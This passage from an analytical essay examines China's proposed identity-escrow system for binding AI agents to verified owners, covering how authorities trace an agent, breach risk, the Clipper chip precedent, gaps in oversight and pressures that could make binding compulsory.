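6. When the agent contacts a marketplace that demands accountability, it uses the credential to produce a fresh proof that it has a verified principal. The marketplace checks the proof and keeps it.

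Wei does the first three steps only once. To add a second agent, she registers another key but doesn't repeat the face scan. A company can also be a principal, in which case the state's company register takes the ministry's place.

| Who | What they hold | What they don't hold |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Wei's name and reference 5519 | Anything about her agents |
| SIC | Reference 5519, her personal identifier, and her agents' keys and addresses | Her name |
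| CNNIC | The agent's address, its public key and where to reach it | Any link to Wei |
| Marketplace | The agent's address and a record of each verified request | Her name, the reference and her personal identifier |
| Court or police, after a trace | Both halves | |

The August 2026 workshop's registry would identify both the agent and its principal, whereas here SIC knows only that the same unnamed person owns certain agents.

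### How the authorities trace one

Suppose Wei's agent takes 800 yuan for a bicycle that never arrives. The buyer complains, and the marketplace hands over its record, which shows the agent's address. A legal authority then orders SIC to disclose the agent's reference, which is 5519, and orders the Ministry of Public Security to identify the person with that reference. Only the authority learns that Wei owns the agent, because SIC never sees her name and the ministry doesn't need to know that the case involves an agent.

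The buyer can't start this process alone. He et al. deliberately made private tracing impossible, because a stalker or a nosy company could use it too. But if the police aren't interested in a victim's complaint, the victim has no other way to learn who cheated him.

The two halves may also be less separate than they look. The Ministry of Public Security, which holds the names, is also in charge of China's police, and He and colleagues include law-enforcement agencies among the authorities that may trace. When the police investigate, they therefore have to approach only one body outside their own ministry, SIC.

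### What a thief would get

The split does protect Wei from businesses, because a marketplace can't sell, leak or hand over a name it never had. This is an improvement on the South Korean law, which left names with the websites.

Splitting the records between two agencies also limits the damage if someone breaks into one of them. A thief who copied SIC's records would get a list of agents and their unnamed owners, while one who copied the ministry's would get names with no agents attached. A leak of the names alone would still be serious. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell what they said were the Shanghai police's records on a billion people.

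The protection weakens over time because Wei's reference number doesn't change. A thief could steal one half this year, steal the other half five years later and join them. Suppose each agency independently has a 2% chance of a major breach every year (an invented figure). Over ten years, each agency's chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The chance that both halves leak is 18% of 18%, or about 3%. A single database holding everything would have an 18% chance of leaking, so the split is still worth having.

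### The Clipper chip

Governments and computer scientists have argued about built-in state access since at least 1993, when the White House announced the Clipper chip. The chip would encrypt telephone calls, but the government could recover each chip's key. To prevent abuse, the government planned to split every key between two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a division of the Treasury. Investigators with legal authorisation would collect both halves.

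For example, suppose a key has four binary digits, and one agency holds 1011 while the other holds 1101. The key has a 0 wherever the two halves match and a 1 wherever they differ, so it is 0110. Either half alone is equally consistent with all 16 possible keys, so it reveals nothing about the key. The halves in China's system reveal more, since SIC can see everything that one person's agents have registered, though not the person's name.

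In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that Clipper users could send a fake version of the data that investigators needed and still make encrypted calls. Few people bought the phones, and the government abandoned Clipper within a few years.

Abelson et al., a group of prominent cryptographers and security researchers, made the general case against such schemes in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997) and *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). Both papers are mainly about access to the content of encrypted messages, but three of their arguments also apply to identity escrow. He et al. give a different answer to each.

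The first objection is that a system built to give investigators access also gives attackers a valuable target. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping functions built into a Greek phone network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. He and colleagues reply that their system has no single database or master key to steal. This is a fair answer to the threat of outside thieves, but a weaker one if someone corrupts the authority that gives the orders, since both agencies would then hand over their halves.

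The second argument is that access makes a system more complicated and so adds mistakes that attackers can exploit. He and colleagues say they have only partly answered this, by dividing records between two offices instead of inventing new cryptography. But they still had to connect a national identity service, a registry, an address system and software on every user's machine, and outsiders can't inspect any of it for mistakes like the one Blaze found.

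Abelson et al. warn that once one government has such access, others will demand it. He et al. admit that no design can address this concern. They say they aren't urging other countries to copy the system, but they also present it as evidence that such a system can work at national scale, and a government that wanted its own would cite that evidence.

### What would stop an improper trace

Officials at both agencies are supposed to check that each request has a valid legal basis, but no technical safeguard stops them from answering one that doesn't. He and colleagues concede that requiring several parties to combine cryptographic keys, as with the five openers in the previous section, would protect better against abuse. They rejected this design because it would have meant rebuilding the national identity service, and they argue that the state would have appointed the key holders anyway.

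Wei wouldn't find out that someone had traced her. Neither agency could tell her, because neither knows that it has helped to identify a particular agent's owner. According to He and colleagues, the authority also doesn't notify people when they are traced as part of a legal proceeding.

An inspector would also struggle to find out. SIC may log that it gave out reference 5519, and the ministry may log that it looked up 5519, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs. Doing so would reveal exactly what the split is meant to hide. He and colleagues suggest regular reviews of who may trace and why, published totals, and an independent body with the power to demand both logs. All three would help, but the system doesn't include them.

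These gaps would make it hard to notice function creep, in which officials gradually use a system for purposes beyond its original one. In June 2022, for example, officials in Zhengzhou gave red health codes to 1,317 customers of rural banks that had frozen their deposits. The codes were meant to restrict the movement of people at risk of spreading Covid-19, but some of the customers had been planning to protest. The city punished five officials. The abuse came to light because people could see that their own codes had turned red, but Wei would not see any such sign.

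A trace can also harm someone even when officials stay within their powers. If a nurse in Wuhan used a bound agent to warn people about an infection at her hospital, the hospital couldn't identify her from the agent's credential, but the police could. In January 2020, Wuhan police accused the doctor Li Wenliang of spreading false statements and reprimanded him for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19.

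He and colleagues propose a test for whether identity escrow is acceptable. If companies are the main threat to people's privacy, escrow protects them well, because companies never see their names. If the state is the main threat, people should hold their own credentials. If courts don't credibly restrain the authorities that trace, they advise: "do not deploy escrow here." They decline to say whether China passes, because that would require legal analysis beyond their expertise.

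Public evidence gives serious reason to doubt that a Chinese court would refuse a trace that the state's leadership wants. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of China's Supreme People's Court, told judges to resist the idea of judicial independence. By He and colleagues' test, the system is therefore hard to defend for anyone whose speech might anger officials, although it may still serve a bicycle seller who mostly worries about marketplaces.

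### Criticism of the online identity service

The anonymous check in the first two steps comes from the National Network Identity Authentication Public Service, which the Ministry of Public Security runs for people logging in to websites and apps. The rules for the service took effect in July 2025. Chinese law already required many online services to verify their users' identities, so people had been giving their names and identity numbers to one company after another. With the new service, a company can confirm that a user is real without receiving those details.

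Many Chinese scholars and users objected when the government published a draft of the plan in 2024. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared the plan to installing a monitor on everyone's online behaviour. Her post soon disappeared from the social media site Weibo. Shen Kui, a law professor at Peking University, worried that people would become afraid to speak or to look things up. In 2025 the groups Article 19 and Chinese Human Rights Defenders also condemned the service as a threat to anonymous expression, which protects people in China from punishment for what they say.

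Supporters of the service are mostly talking about privacy from companies, while critics are mostly talking about privacy from the government. The service reduces what companies know about people, which matters because companies leak and misuse personal data. But a police ministry that confirms people's identities for many websites can learn which websites each person uses, where it previously had to ask each company. He et al. call the service private by design, but it is private only from companies. Their agent system depends on the service and has the same weakness.

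The service can also return a user's actual name to government agencies with special authorisation, but SIC uses the mode that doesn't return names. A policy change could therefore undo the split if the government allowed SIC to receive names and SIC chose to receive them.

### What services can see, and whom they can ban

Wei's agent keeps the same public address everywhere, so services can match their records of it. The identity system won't give them Wei's name, but one of them may already have it. Using a different pseudonym at each service, as in the workshop's registry, would prevent this matching. Wei could get a similar result by running a separate agent for each purpose. The proofs don't reveal that the agents share an owner, although SIC would still know that they do.

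The same separation makes it hard for a marketplace to keep a cheat out. If it bans Wei's agent, she can bind another in a few minutes and return unrecognized. He et al. admit that this weakens reputation and bans.

SIC can cut off all of a person's agents at once by cancelling the credentials attached to reference 5519. The next time any of them has to produce a proof, the service will reject it. SIC is supposed to do this only when an authorised government agency formally asks, so the marketplace can't order it. According to He and colleagues, who call this a "kill switch", several things remain unsettled, including which agencies can use it and how a person could appeal. Someone whose agents are cut off by mistake might lose a business that depends on them, even if the authorities never look up that person's name.

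Agents can also create sub-agents, which may use the parent's key. If one of 20 sub-agents sharing a key sends a threat, the signature links it to the group, and so to Wei, but doesn't show which sub-agent sent it or why.

### Whether a remedy needs a name

He and colleagues argue that when an agent causes legal harm, such as fraud or a broken contract, only attribution to a person or company gives the victim a legal remedy. They consider three alternatives:

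- Someone can monitor everything an agent does, but if nobody knows who owns it, the victim still has no one to sue.
- A bad reputation warns the next customer without repaying the last one.
- Safeguards stop some harm in advance, and the victim needs help with the rest.

They regard all three as useful additions to attribution.

The argument holds for damages, since a court has to order somebody to pay them, but not for every remedy. A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment without knowing who received it, and a website can remove an anonymous libel. In the United States, a trademark owner who can't find the holder of an infringing domain name can sue over the domain itself and take control of it. SIC can likewise cut off an unnamed person's agents.

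Attribution also isn't enough when the police can't reach the principal. Much of the telephone and online fraud against Chinese victims comes from compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia. If a fraudster there has bound an agent in China, the Chinese police can trace it to a name, but they need another government to make the arrest. If the fraudster runs an unbound agent from abroad, SIC has no record of it, so the police can't begin a trace.

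A foreign victim has a similar problem. If Wei's agent cheats a buyer in France, a French court can't order SIC or the ministry to answer. Countries have no agreements yet to recognise one another's agent identities, according to He and colleagues. They think a country with reliable courts should refuse tracing requests from a country without them, unless the request meets the first country's standards. They predict agents will end up in separate national or regional networks as a result. That would protect dissidents abroad, but the French buyer would probably not get his money back.

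Identifying a culprit in China may not help the victim either if the culprit can't pay. For example, someone who lost 50,000 yuan gains little from a judgment against a student with no savings.

An agent may also be bound to a straw principal, someone who lends their identity to the agent's real operator. He et al. expect a market in borrowed identities, as with other real-name systems, and admit that checking people only once makes it worse. One person who passes the face scan can bind any number of agents. If a fraudster pays a student 500 yuan to bind 1,000 agents, each agent costs half a yuan, so blocking them one at a time does little to discourage spam. SIC could detect 1,000 agents under one reference number and set a limit, but He et al. don't describe one.

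### How binding could stop being voluntary

No Chinese law currently requires people to bind their agents through this system, and services may accept unbound agents. Some critics see the system as compulsory registration, and He and colleagues cite these facts in response.

Services could make binding compulsory in practice without a law. Alipay and WeChat Pay handle most mobile payments in China. If both refused unbound agents, an agent without a credential could still read web pages but would have trouble buying anything. Each company would have a sensible reason for the rule, such as reducing fraud. He and colleagues accept that the pressure to bind will grow as more services demand proof.

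The government may also act directly. Xinhua (2026) reported that in May 2026 three government bodies, including the National Development and Reform Commission, which oversees SIC, issued guidelines on agents. According to Geopolitechs, the guidelines discuss platforms for registering agents and giving them digital identities. Securities Times reported that in June an official at the market regulator said the regulator would make the standards on identity codes mandatory "in due course". This would make some form of identity code compulsory, but not necessarily the use of SIC's service.

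He and colleagues say that if a law made binding compulsory, they would have to reassess when the system is acceptable. For instance, a person wrongly rejected by the face scan can't bind an agent at all. They note that face recognition fails more often for some groups than for others, and they can't say how a rejected person would appeal, because that is up to the Ministry of Public Security.
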